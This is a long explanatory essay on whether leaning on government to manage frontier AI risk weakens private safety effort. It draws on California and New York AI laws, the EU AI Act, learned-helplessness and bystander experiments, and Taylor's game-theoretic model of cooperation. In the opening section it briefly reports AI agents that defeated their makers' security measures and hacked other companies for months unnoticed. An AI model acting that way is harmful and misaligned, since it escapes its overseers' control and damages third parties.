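# Does relying on government to manage AI risk weaken private responsibility?

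## The argument and the present division of responsibility

Several groups share the work of limiting the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies test their models before release, businesses and individual users check what the models produce, researchers look for faults, and governments write and enforce laws. Some people argue that those who rely on government for safety wait for a regulator to act, lose the habit of caution, and end up worse protected than if they had never expected help. People who make this argument call this learned helplessness, a term psychologists use for passivity after harmful events that a person or animal could not control. The argument could be right even if the term does not fit.

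The stakes are highest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists what had alarmed officials by September of that year: apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that defeated their makers' security measures and hacked other companies, sometimes for months before anyone noticed.

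No well-known text makes the whole argument about AI. It has to be pieced together from related claims by writers who do not necessarily accept the rest of it. *How Private Governance Mitigates AI Risk* (Hemphill and Longstreet, 2023) argues that private arrangements reduce the danger, which is a weaker claim than that public ones undermine them. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close to describing the passivity when it says that nearly everyone in power seems to imagine somebody else will solve the problem. But it is describing the powerful themselves, and its complaint is that governments have done too little. Relying on private governance may also weaken public action. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by fathomai, argues that industry self-regulation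 can reduce political support for binding rules because it looks like accountability without supplying much.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the reasoning is this:

1. Those who expect government to handle a technology's risks do less about those risks themselves.
2. The loss lasts, because skills and habits decay when people stop using them.
3. The private effort lost is worth more than what government adds.
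4. Looking to government therefore leaves society less safe.

Private effort can fall without leaving the public less safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's own tests catch 60 of every 100 dangerous faults in a model, and that government inspectors are then added who catch half of whatever the company misses. If the company keeps up its effort, the total rises to 80. If the company relaxes and catches only 40, the inspectors catch 30 of the remaining 60, and the total is 70, still better than before. The public is worse off than it was without inspectors only if the company's own catch drops below 20. Economists call this fall in private effort crowding out, and anyone who argues that it makes the public less safe has to show that it is large as well as that it happens.

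The decay of skills matters once the inspectors leave. If they leave after five years, a company that can rebuild its old testing programme at once goes back to catching 60 faults, but one whose testers have moved on and whose methods are out of date still catches only 40. On these figures, the public gained while the inspectors were there and lost when they left, so a verdict on the argument depends partly on how long government support lasts.

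The argument also concerns expectation, and people can expect far more of a government than it does. If the company relaxes because it believes inspectors are coming, and none come, the total is 40 and nobody has added anything. This is the worst of the cases, but it is a poor guide to policy because people could fix it by no longer waiting, or the government could fix it by acting.

### Companies, users and citizens

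Private effort to manage AI risk comes from at least three groups: the companies that build frontier AI, the users and businesses that deploy it, and the citizens and researchers who monitor it from outside. These groups do different things to manage risk and have different reasons to stop doing them.

What AI developers did before regulation is weak evidence against the claim that relying on government weakens private responsibility. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) both contain a finding, in nearly the same words, that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Years of public talk about regulation therefore did not stop these developers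 from acting. However, the legislators added that not every developer's disclosures were consistent or sufficient. The companies also wrote their frameworks when they had little government protection to rely on, so their conduct then cannot settle what they do once a regulator is in place.

Businesses that deploy AI are more likely than developers to be passive about risk, since they did not build the model and often cannot inspect it. *Risk Regulation of Generative AI*, a case study of a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in Australian government agencies, found that risk control largely depended on staff reviewing and fact-checking the output, on readiness testing, and on contractual assurances from the vendor. The staff lacked the time, knowledge and experience to check well. The agencies relied on a supplier, and a deployer could rely in the same way on a state's approval, or on approval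 it wrongly assumes the state has given. New York, for example, will require large developers to file a disclosure statement giving their identity, addresses, owners and contact persons. A hospital manager who sees a company on the state's published list might wrongly conclude that the state has found its models safe.

For citizens and outside researchers, looking to government often involves effort of their own. In November 2026, Moses (2026) described in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* being surprised at an estimate that only 15 full-time workers dealt with AI safety in California state legislation. Moses took this as a reason to get involved, and mapped the existing laws and the openings for new ones. One forum post proves little about the public at large, and plenty of other people may well stop paying attention once they hear that a law has passed. But it does show that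 believing government is useful can motivate a person to act. Passivity follows more obviously from the opposite belief, that nothing one does will matter. *Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk*, an essay on earlier technologies such as railroads, similarly links institutions' faltering responses to diffused responsibility and to doubt that action would work.

### Four things a government can do

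"Looking to government" is just as vague. A government can set rules, provide protection itself, compensate people for losses, or threaten to act, and there is no reason to expect all four to affect private effort in the same way.

A company that wanted to be careful anyway may welcome government rules, since its rivals then bear similar costs. Another may treat the legal minimum as all that anyone can ask of it, and cut whatever it did beyond that.

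The argument applies most naturally where the state does part of the protective work with its own staff, because a company can drop a test that somebody else will run. In New York, for example, the governor has launched an AI research centre at the state university's Binghamton campus, backed by $55 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A Chinese-language news report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, adds that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and that the state plans to bring in more than 80 researchers, who will also help review the safety frameworks companies submit. Such reviews, however, give companies a reason to do their own work properly, because an examiner will read it.

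A company that expects a compensation scheme to cover part of the harm it causes may take less care to avoid that harm, a tendency that economists call moral hazard. Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law sets up a fund for victims, so this worry is mostly about schemes that legislators might create. Private insurance could also cover some losses, but fathomai argues that insurers cannot price AI risk until government action produces clear standards of liability (the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused). If so, this private safeguard depends on the government acting first.

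A state can threaten regulation with little effort, and the threat can work in two ways. Companies may improve their practices early, hoping to head off a law or shape it, or they may hold back spending until they know what the law will require. California is making such threats now. In November 2026, its governor announced recommendations for baseline state standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations, which are not yet law, also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

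### Who does what in December 2026

Frontier companies still do most of the technical safety work. They decide which capabilities to test for, at what level a result counts as dangerous, and which precautions to take in response. But the legal standing of those decisions has changed.

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of the American laws to apply. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but its main obligations fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover,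 among other things, the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, the company must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

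Developers owe some duties to the state instead of the public. They must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. Employees who work on these risks are protected from retaliation when they report a serious danger. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them.

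The California Legislature also made it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework. A company that once could have dropped a promise without telling anyone now faces a penalty for breaking it. The company may still rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. As Moses points out, no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. The legislators acknowledged that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". *Trust but Verify* (2026), by a Carnegie Endowment team that includes Ziosi and has Scott Singer as lead writer, says that under this design companies, which hold much of the expertise, choose their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the power to check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls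 mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

Arrangements for independent checks are less developed. In September 2026 California's governor signed two further laws, one creating a scheme to certify independent verification organisations and the other a registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to be audited. State agencies have until 1 May 2027 to publish the certification criteria.

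New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to SB 53 but is not yet in force. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced the original computing-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. It also delayed enforcement until January 2027 and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

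From 1 January 2027, large developers must also publish and follow a framework in New York, and must describe their methods "in detail". Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The New York State Senate bill also provides for a permanent office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by charges on the large developers, that can write further rules and ask for additional reporting. That office opened its registration portal in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team on 17 November. According to Chip Dispatch, a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, starts in 2027.

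These state laws may not last. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI, and a June 2026 executive order called only for a voluntary testing framework. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judge to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, not yet formally introduced, that would create a federal framework and override state laws on AI model development for three years. If the draft became law and the federal framework proved weak, companies that had already let their own safeguards slip would leave the public poorly protected.

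The European Union has gone further in imposing binding duties. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes that this category begins at 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to fine providers for breaches since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

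A code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet their duties under the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, a company writes a safety framework, applies it to each model and reports the results to the AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must still meet the Act's duties and show how it does so. The arrangement resembles SB 53 in that companies draft much of their own safety policy, but in Europe a regulator can find the policy inadequate under a standard that the company did not write.

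An amendment has since changed the timetable for other parts of the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postpones the rules for many "high-risk" systems, including AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date for these stand-alone uses as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the original. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the high-risk deadlines as a whole move to 2027 and 2028. The amendment also added prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, and widened the AI Office's role. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the office now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose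 model, except in some areas reserved for national authorities.

The delay changes little for the makers of frontier models, because their own obligations had already taken effect. It matters more to businesses that deploy AI. Suppose a bank had put off checking its credit-scoring system because European rules were due in August 2026. Those rules will now not bind it until December 2027, and in the meantime neither the rules nor the bank's own checks protect its customers.

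## What learned helplessness is, and whether reliance on government fits it

Learned helplessness comes from going through harm that one was powerless to stop, so the term doesn't fit most of what happens when people leave AI safety to government. A company that cuts its testing because it trusts an inspector could still find faults, but it has stopped looking because it thinks someone else will. The term comes closer to describing citizens who believe that nobody can change the course of AI. But their problem is usually that no institution responds to them, and having government do less would not solve it.

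The choice of term matters in practice, because a remedy for one kind of passivity can fail on another or make it worse.

### The experiments on dogs and students

In the 1960s, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania noticed that dogs given electric shocks in a harness later failed to escape shocks in a different apparatus, even though they only had to jump a barrier. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested whether the cause was the shocks themselves or the dogs' lack of control over them.

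The experiment used 24 dogs, eight to a group. Dogs in the "escape" group received 64 shocks in the harness and could end each one by pressing a panel beside the head. Dogs in the "yoked" group received 64 shocks of the same strength, each lasting as long as the escape group's average for that shock, but their panels did nothing. These two groups therefore received the same amount of shock and differed only in whether they could stop it. A control group never went into the harness.

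All the dogs then had ten trials in a box divided in two by a barrier. In each trial, the lights went out, and ten seconds later a current ran through the floor until the dog jumped the barrier or the trial timed out. On average, the escape group failed to escape the shock in 2.63 of the ten trials, the control group in 2.25, and the yoked group in 7.25. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed at least nine times, and when Seligman and Maier retested those six a week later, five failed every trial.

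Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned in the harness that nothing they did affected when a shock ended. The dogs still expected this in the box, where it was false, and so had little reason to jump. Some occasionally jumped and stopped the shock, but went back to enduring it on later trials.

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, define control by comparing two probabilities. Let O be an outcome, such as the end of a shock, and let A be an act open to the animal. The animal has no control over O if, for every such act,

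P(O | A) = P(O | not A).

An outcome is uncontrollable when it is equally likely whether or not the animal acts. If even one act changes that likelihood, the animal has some control. To count as learned helplessness, reliance on government would have to involve an outcome that is uncontrollable in this sense.

Earlier success at escaping shocks protected dogs against becoming passive. In a second experiment, Seligman and Maier let nine dogs practise escaping in the box before giving them inescapable shocks in the harness. Those dogs later escaped as well as dogs that had received no shocks in the harness. Being used to shocks was not enough to protect dogs, since nine others whose first shocks in the box had been inescapable were not protected. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) reversed the passivity by repeatedly forcing helpless dogs to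 make the move that ended the shock.

People behaved similarly in a milder test. Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, recruited 96 psychology students and played a series of loud tones to two-thirds of them. A recording told these students that they could do something to stop the tone, but the button they were given worked for only half of them. All 96 students then moved to a second device, on which sliding a knob to the correct side stopped the tone. Students who had faced an unstoppable tone failed on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13% for those whose button had worked and 11% for those who had skipped the first stage.

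This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with dogs because Hiroto did not match the length of the tones. Students without control heard each tone for five seconds, while students with control heard it for an average of 1.4 seconds. Both groups rated the tone as about equally unpleasant, so extra stress is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

Another part of Hiroto's experiment bears more directly on government. Before the second stage, Hiroto told half the students that stopping the tone depended on their skill. He told the other half that the experimenter controlled the solution and that they could only guess. The students who expected to guess reacted more slowly and prevented the tone an average of 3.2 times, compared with 6.1 times for the others. However, once the tone had started, they were no more likely than the others to fail to stop it. Believing that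 someone else was in charge therefore reduced effort somewhat. But these students had also been told that their skill made no difference, and nobody had told them that the experimenter would look after them.

### How people explain their failures

In *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) revised the theory because people ask why they have failed, and their answer affects what they do next. In the revised theory, a person notices that their actions make no difference, decides why, and uses that explanation to predict whether future actions will also be futile. Expecting futility makes them passive, so someone who has just been through an uncontrollable event will not become helpless if they expect to have control next time.

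People can attribute a failure to a cause that is lasting or temporary, broad or narrow, and internal or external. Suppose a citizen writes to a legislator about AI and gets no reply. A citizen who thinks the office was busy that week will probably write again, but one who decides that politicians never listen to anybody may stop writing letters, attending public meetings and voting. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* reports an experiment in which depressed people did much better when they attributed their failure to the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence, which suggests that such explanations affect performance.

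Abramson and colleagues also distinguished universal from personal helplessness. A father whose child has an incurable disease believes that neither he nor anyone else can help, so his helplessness is universal. A student who keeps failing despite tutors and extensive study believes that others could pass, so this helplessness is personal. They quote the psychologist Albert Bandura on how such differences affect the remedy. People who doubt their own abilities need to develop them, but people who give up because their surroundings do not respond need those surroundings to change.

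### The reversal of the theory

Two of the theory's founders now believe they had the mechanism backwards. As Baratta and colleagues explain it, prolonged harm triggers intense activity in a region of the brainstem, which makes an animal passive by default, without it having to learn that it lacks control. If the animal learns that it does have control, part of the prefrontal cortex dampens the brainstem's response.

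The evidence comes mostly from male rats that could end shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. When researchers silenced the relevant part of the cortex, the rats still ended the shocks, but later they were as passive as rats that had had no control. When researchers activated the same area in rats whose wheels did nothing, those rats later escaped well. Rats that had controlled shocks at 35 days old were still protected against the effects of uncontrollable ones 56 days later. Control gave female rats no such protection, apparently because they had learned to turn the wheel as a habit, which relies on a different brain circuit.

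If acting successfully is what prevents passivity, this research could support the argument that relying on government weakens private responsibility better than the original theory could. Officials who took over every safety task would leave companies and users with less practice at succeeding. But the experiments do not show that protection makes anyone passive. The dogs in Seligman and Maier's control group, which had received no shocks, are the nearest equivalent to people whom a government has kept from harm, and they escaped as readily as the dogs that had learned to end the shocks. Dogs with no earlier practice did become passive after they received inescapable shocks. The corresponding worry about AI is much narrower than the claim that safety makes people careless, since it concerns only people who have long been safe and then face a harm they cannot stop.

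The research also gives little support to the idea that the loss lasts. According to Baratta and colleagues, the passivity that follows inescapable shock usually wears off within two or three days. The five dogs that still failed after a week had already failed in the same box the day after their first shocks, and Seligman and Maier suspected the box might have prolonged the effect.

### Companies, users and citizens against the definition

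A company under a safety rule does not meet the condition, because its actions affect both the penalty and the harm. California's SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so the developer can avoid the fine by following the framework. Its testing also changes the chance that it will release a dangerous model. A regulator could create helplessness by punishing companies regardless of their conduct, for instance by fining careful and careless developers alike after every accident. Compulsion alone would not be enough, since Seligman and colleagues used it to get helpless dogs moving again.

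Helplessness is easier to imagine in a company's employees than in the company as a whole. A safety researcher whose warnings have never delayed a release might well stop writing them. Management would be the cause, and a law protecting employees who warn the government about dangers would give the researcher another way to have some effect.

Users of a certified product are a more mixed case. A hospital manager might stop checking an AI system's summaries of patient records because the supplier holds a certificate. If checks would still catch errors, the manager has control and has chosen not to use it. This differs from helplessness because the manager thinks checking is unnecessary, not useless. A plain statement of what the certificate covers might correct the mistake. Another manager may have given up checking because the staff cannot tell a good summary from a bad one. That resembles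 personal helplessness, since a better-trained team could do the job, and the remedy is training or access to an expert. Withdrawing the certificate would not help this manager and would remove whatever protection it gave.

The term best fits citizens who think that no one can change AI's course. One person's letter or vote rarely changes what a frontier company builds, so the two probabilities in the definition are nearly equal for that person. If the citizen also believes that no legislator, court or campaign can change what the company builds, this is universal helplessness. Bandura's remedy is then to make the person's surroundings respond to their actions. In practice, this means an institution that can act on what citizens tell it, which would usually require more government capacity, or at least a more responsive government.

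A government can still cause this kind of passivity by inviting public comments and ignoring them, or by closing a channel through which people had some influence. The draft federal bill that would override state AI laws might close such a channel for people who have been working on those laws. They would have learned from experience that their efforts came to nothing. But even in these cases, the harm would come from the government shutting people out, and it could also affect people who had never relied on government.

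Many passive citizens do not fit the term, because they have never tried to influence AI policy and so have never failed. They may be busy or unworried, or they may have heard that the matter is hopeless. The effect of Hiroto's instructions suggests that hearing this can slow people down, though it was weaker than the effect of facing a tone that participants could not stop.

Researchers have begun to apply the term to AI, but to reliance on AI tools rather than on government. *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education* hypothesizes that students who depend on AI tools stop seeing a link between their effort and their results, become helpless, and lose motivation. Even for AI tools, *The psychological mechanisms and behavioral determinants of academic integrity* reports that direct evidence linking learned helplessness to AI use is limited.

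### Passivity that comes from being helped

Research in nursing homes is much closer to the complaint about government. Baltes, Honn and colleagues (1983), in *On the social ecology of dependence and independence in elderly nursing home residents*, observed 40 residents for 14 days on each of three occasions, three months apart, and recorded how other people responded to the residents' behaviour. The people around them consistently supported dependent behaviour in self-care, but did not respond consistently when residents looked after themselves.

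Baltes and colleagues discussed these results in relation to learned helplessness, but the mechanism is close to the opposite. Nothing the yoked dogs did in the harness had any effect, whereas acting dependently in the nursing home reliably brought residents attention and help. A resident who learned this had learned how to control the people nearby. Psychologists call the result learned dependency. The observations show that dependent behaviour brought attention and help, but they do not by themselves prove that the attention made anyone more dependent.

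Margaret Baltes and Hans-Werner Wahl later described "dependency-support scripts", in which caregivers treat older people as needing help whether or not they do. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* calls the evidence for these scripts strong and adds that staff can create needs in residents who did not have them. Alexis de Tocqueville voiced a similar fear about the state in the nineteenth century, that people it looks after too thoroughly will lose the capacity to act for themselves.

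Help can also have the reverse effect. *The dependency paradox in close relationships* (2007) tested the hypothesis that people are less dependent and function more independently when a partner responds to their distress at times when they need help. Its title gives the result as "accepting dependence promotes independence". Couples are very different from companies and regulators, but the contrast with the nursing home suggests that the effect of help depends on whether the person needed it.

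For AI, the nursing-home pattern would require a government that steps in whenever companies neglect their safety work and ignores them when they do it well. If a regulator ran free tests for developers with poor testing programmes, while those with good programmes paid for their own, developers would have a reason to let their programmes decline. By contrast, government help with something a company cannot do alone, such as judging a risk that depends on secret military information, would not replace private effort.

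### Waiting for somebody else

People may also hold back because others present could act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put university students in separate rooms to talk about their personal problems over an intercom. Each student then heard what sounded like another participant having a seizure. All the other participants' voices were recordings.

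Among students who thought they alone could hear the victim, 85% reported the seizure before the victim's voice cut off. The figure was 62% when they believed one other person was listening and 31% when they believed four others were. They could not tell what the others were doing, so each could suppose that somebody had already gone for help. Many of those who never reported the seizure had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that the students who had not reported it were still torn between acting and not acting, so they had not learned that acting was futile.

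Having more bystanders mostly delayed help in this experiment. If each of *n* bystanders acts independently and has a probability *p* of helping, the chance that at least one will help is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With the figures above, each bystander was almost two-thirds less likely to help in a group of five than alone, but the victim's chance of getting help before the voice cut off barely changed. It was 85% with one bystander, 86% with two and 84% with five. After 45 seconds, however, about half of the lone bystanders had acted, while nobody in the groups of five had. A similar delay could be harmful with AI if a dangerous capability spread while each observer waited for another to raise the alarm.

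Darley and Latané did not test whether the presence of an authority, such as a government, makes bystanders less likely to help. They kept the experimenter out of the discussion because the experimenter would obviously have been responsible for dealing with the emergency. They did tell a few students that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward, and all five of those students reported the seizure. Five people are too few to settle anything, but there was no sign that a more capable bystander made them passive. The students who helped took responsibility by going to find someone in charge.

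Something like diffusion of responsibility seems to occur among powerful people who deal with AI. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who say regulation will fix the problem. It also reports that Google's chief executive called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that humanity becomes more likely to rally as the risk rises. These are impressions from meetings and one executive's remarks, so they cannot show how common the attitude is, but they do show that officials and companies are each waiting for the other to act.

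Diffusion of responsibility is more likely when people are unsure who is doing what. A vague promise that government will "deal with AI" adds to that uncertainty. A law that names who must test a model and makes them publish what they did reduces it, so specific regulation is part of the solution if diffusion is the real problem.

### What is left of the argument without the term

People could do less about a risk they expect government to handle without having learned helplessness. Diffusion of responsibility, learned dependency, or moral hazard could produce that result, as could the lulling effect, in which people take less care because they believe a safety rule already protects them. In all of these, people respond to what they think others will do or pay for, and they would probably change their behavior again if their beliefs or incentives changed.

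Showing that the loss lasts would require different evidence. Lost expertise may be slow to rebuild, but we cannot infer that from the passivity of shocked rats, which was short-lived. Baltes and colleagues found that residents' behaviour stayed much the same over three rounds of observation, but the people around them also kept responding in the same way. The study therefore does not show how residents would have behaved if staff had begun to encourage independence.

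None of this research shows that the loss of private effort outweighs what government adds. The bystander figures are a reason not to assume it does, since the victim's eventual chance of getting help stayed almost the same even though each person's effort fell sharply.

Describing a company as helpless also conflicts with the call for private responsibility, because it excuses a choice the company could have made differently. Nobody blames a dog for failing to escape after 64 shocks that it could not stop, but a company with money, expertise and access to its own models is not in that position.

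## The older argument that state help weakens the capacity to act

Political writers worried about reliance on government long before psychologists studied helplessness. They also gave a reason, which the shock experiments do not, why a loss of private effort might last and even grow. They argued that people lose abilities they do not use and lose the habit of working together. The argument is plausible for tasks that people could do for themselves and would learn from. It is much weaker for dangers that one person imposes on another, and its best-known proponents wanted government to deal with those.

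### The premises

The Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt wrote *The Sphere and Duties of Government*, now better known as *The Limits of State Action*, in the early 1790s, though the whole book appeared only in 1852, after his death. Humboldt thought the state should only provide security, by protecting people from foreign enemies and from each other. He did not want it to promote their "positive welfare", which for him included poor relief, support for farming and trade, and protection against natural disasters.

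Humboldt's argument starts from the premise that people develop their abilities by using them. He wrote that the labourer who tends a garden is perhaps more truly its owner than the idle person who enjoys its fruit. Mill (1859) took up the same idea in *On Liberty*. He thought that officials may do a job better on average than private citizens, but that it is often better to leave the job to citizens anyway, because doing it exercises their judgement and teaches them about the subject. His examples included juries, local government and voluntary charities. This approach accepts somewhat worse results now in return for more capable citizens later. It is easiest to defend when the people who learn also suffer the consequences of their mistakes, which is often not so when a company tests a dangerous AI model badly.

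The second premise is that people who receive help hand over responsibility along with the work. Humboldt wrote that someone whom the state often guides "fancies himself released from an anxiety which he sees transferred to other hands". He thought such a person comes to believe he owes nothing beyond what the law demands, and counts every successful evasion of the law as a gain.

He added that people who rely on the state for themselves will also leave it to care for their neighbours. He thought that poor laws destroyed compassion, and that the classes government oppressed or overlooked had the closest ties. Those ties are weak evidence that poor laws destroy compassion, since oppressed people may stick together because they have a common enemy.

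The last premise is that the loss reinforces itself. Tocqueville argued in *Democracy in America* that the more a government takes the place of associations, the more citizens lose the idea of joining together and the more they need the government. He was amused to hear that 100,000 Americans had publicly promised not to drink strong liquor, until he saw that they were trying to make sobriety respectable. He guessed that in France each of them would have written separately to ask the government to supervise the bars.

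Tocqueville feared that reliance on the state would end in an "immense and tutelary power" that looked after people's needs and kept them in "perpetual childhood". He thought elections would not solve the problem, because people who had stopped running their own affairs would be bad at choosing who should run them. The condition he describes resembles learned dependency more than learned helplessness, since people give up tasks that somebody else reliably does for them.

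None of these writers measured the effect. Humboldt conceded that he might have exaggerated, explaining that he had followed the consequences of state interference as far as they would go. An essay in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* notes that the state he knew lacked the administrative capacity to reach into society as modern states do. If the effect were as strong as he believed, modern citizens should have almost stopped helping each other or organising anything. They have not, so either the effect is weaker or something else offsets it.

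### Taylor's model of cooperation and decay

Taylor (1987), in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, restated the argument using game theory. Taylor challenged a common justification of the state, found in Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, that people will not voluntarily provide goods such as peace because each person benefits from them whether or not they contribute. The usual model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if neither did.

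Hume's own example was two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow. Suppose, with invented figures, that two neighbours share a drainage ditch, and that each decides every month whether to clear half of it. Clearing half costs the person who does it 4 points and is worth 3 points to each of them. One neighbour's monthly payoffs are then:

| | The other clears | The other shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Clears** | 2 | −1 |
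| **Shirks** | 3 | 0 |

If they play only once, both will shirk, since 3 is more than 2 and 0 is more than −1. Playing every month changes the calculation, because shirking today can cost a neighbour the other's help later. Suppose each neighbour clears for as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other shirks. Let *d* be the value today of a point that arrives next month, so that *d* = 0.5 means that next month's point is worth half as much as one today. Continuing to clear is worth

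2 + 2*d* + 2*d*<sup>2</sup> + … = 2/(1 − *d*).

Shirking brings 3 points now and nothing afterwards. Clearing is at least as good if 2/(1 − *d*) ≥ 3, which means *d* ≥ 1/3. A neighbour with *d* = 0.5 compares 4 points with 3 and keeps clearing, while one with *d* = 0.2 compares 2.5 with 3 and shirks. In general, if *T* is the payoff from shirking while the other cooperates, *R* the payoff when both cooperate and *P* the payoff when both shirk, the condition is

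*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Two people who care enough about the future can therefore cooperate without being forced to. According to Taylor, Hume missed this possibility. Cooperation is not guaranteed, because if each neighbour expects the other to shirk every month, neither has a reason to start clearing. It is also harder in larger groups, where people cannot as easily make their own cooperation depend on everyone else's.

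Now suppose the state imposes a 2-point fine for shirking. Shirking then brings 1 point if the other neighbour clears and −2 if the other shirks, so clearing is better in both cases. Neither neighbour has to think about the future or trust the other. Taylor argued that this weakens people's capacity to cooperate. People under a state get little practice at cooperating and see few voluntary acts by others, so they do not become confident that others would cooperate without being forced.

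Extending the example shows how that could make the state seem necessary. Suppose each neighbour believes there is a probability *q* that the other will clear for as long as the favour is returned, and a probability 1 − *q* that the other will always shirk. With *d* = 0.5 and no fines, starting to clear is worth 4*q* − (1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 1, while shirking is worth 3*q*. Clearing is worthwhile only if *q* is at least 0.5. If both neighbours begin with *q* = 0.7, they cooperate. If years of fines reduce *q* to 0.4, the ditch stays clear until the fines end, and then both neighbours shirk. Anyone who sees the blocked ditch will conclude that the neighbours needed the fines all along. Taylor compared the state to an addictive drug because the more of it people have, the more they "need" it.

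The weak point in the argument is the claim that *q* falls. A neighbour who sees the other half of the ditch clear for years might instead become more confident, or come to clear the ditch out of habit. Game theory cannot settle which of these happens, though field experiments on rules and cooperation offer some evidence. Taylor admitted that he had made this part of the case "rather inconclusively".

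Frontier AI has some of the features that favour private cooperation in the model. There are only a few developers, and they deal with each other repeatedly. But a developer can respond to a rival's carelessness only if that carelessness is visible, and most safety testing happens inside each company. A legal rule can supply information that voluntary cooperation needs, as California's SB 53 does by requiring disclosures.

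The model is less encouraging when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose the ditch mainly protects a village downstream, and clearing half of it gives each neighbour only 1 point, while the one who clears it still loses 4. If both clear their halves, each loses 2 points overall, so both prefer to leave the ditch blocked, however patient they are and however much they trust each other. Many of the people a dangerous AI model could hurt are outsiders like these villagers.

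### Evidence from blood donation and welfare states

Taylor's main evidence came from Richard Titmuss's study of blood donation, *The Gift Relationship*. In England and Wales, where almost all donors gave voluntarily, supply kept pace with steeply rising demand between 1948 and 1968. In the United States, only 9% of donations in 1967 were purely voluntary, and shortages were serious. Japan bought no blood in 1951 but later bought 98% of it, and its shortages were even worse. Some English donors said they gave because a stranger's blood had saved them or a relative. Taylor also cited an experiment in which drivers who had just passed a man changing a woman's tyre were more likely to stop for a second woman with a flat.

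These findings fit the idea that seeing altruism encourages altruism, although, as Taylor said, they do not confirm it. They do not support the idea that the state destroys altruism. The public health service collected the blood in England and Wales, while the American and Japanese systems relied much more on payment. If anything, the comparison shows that voluntary giving did well in a state service that organised the collection and let donors decide whether to give.

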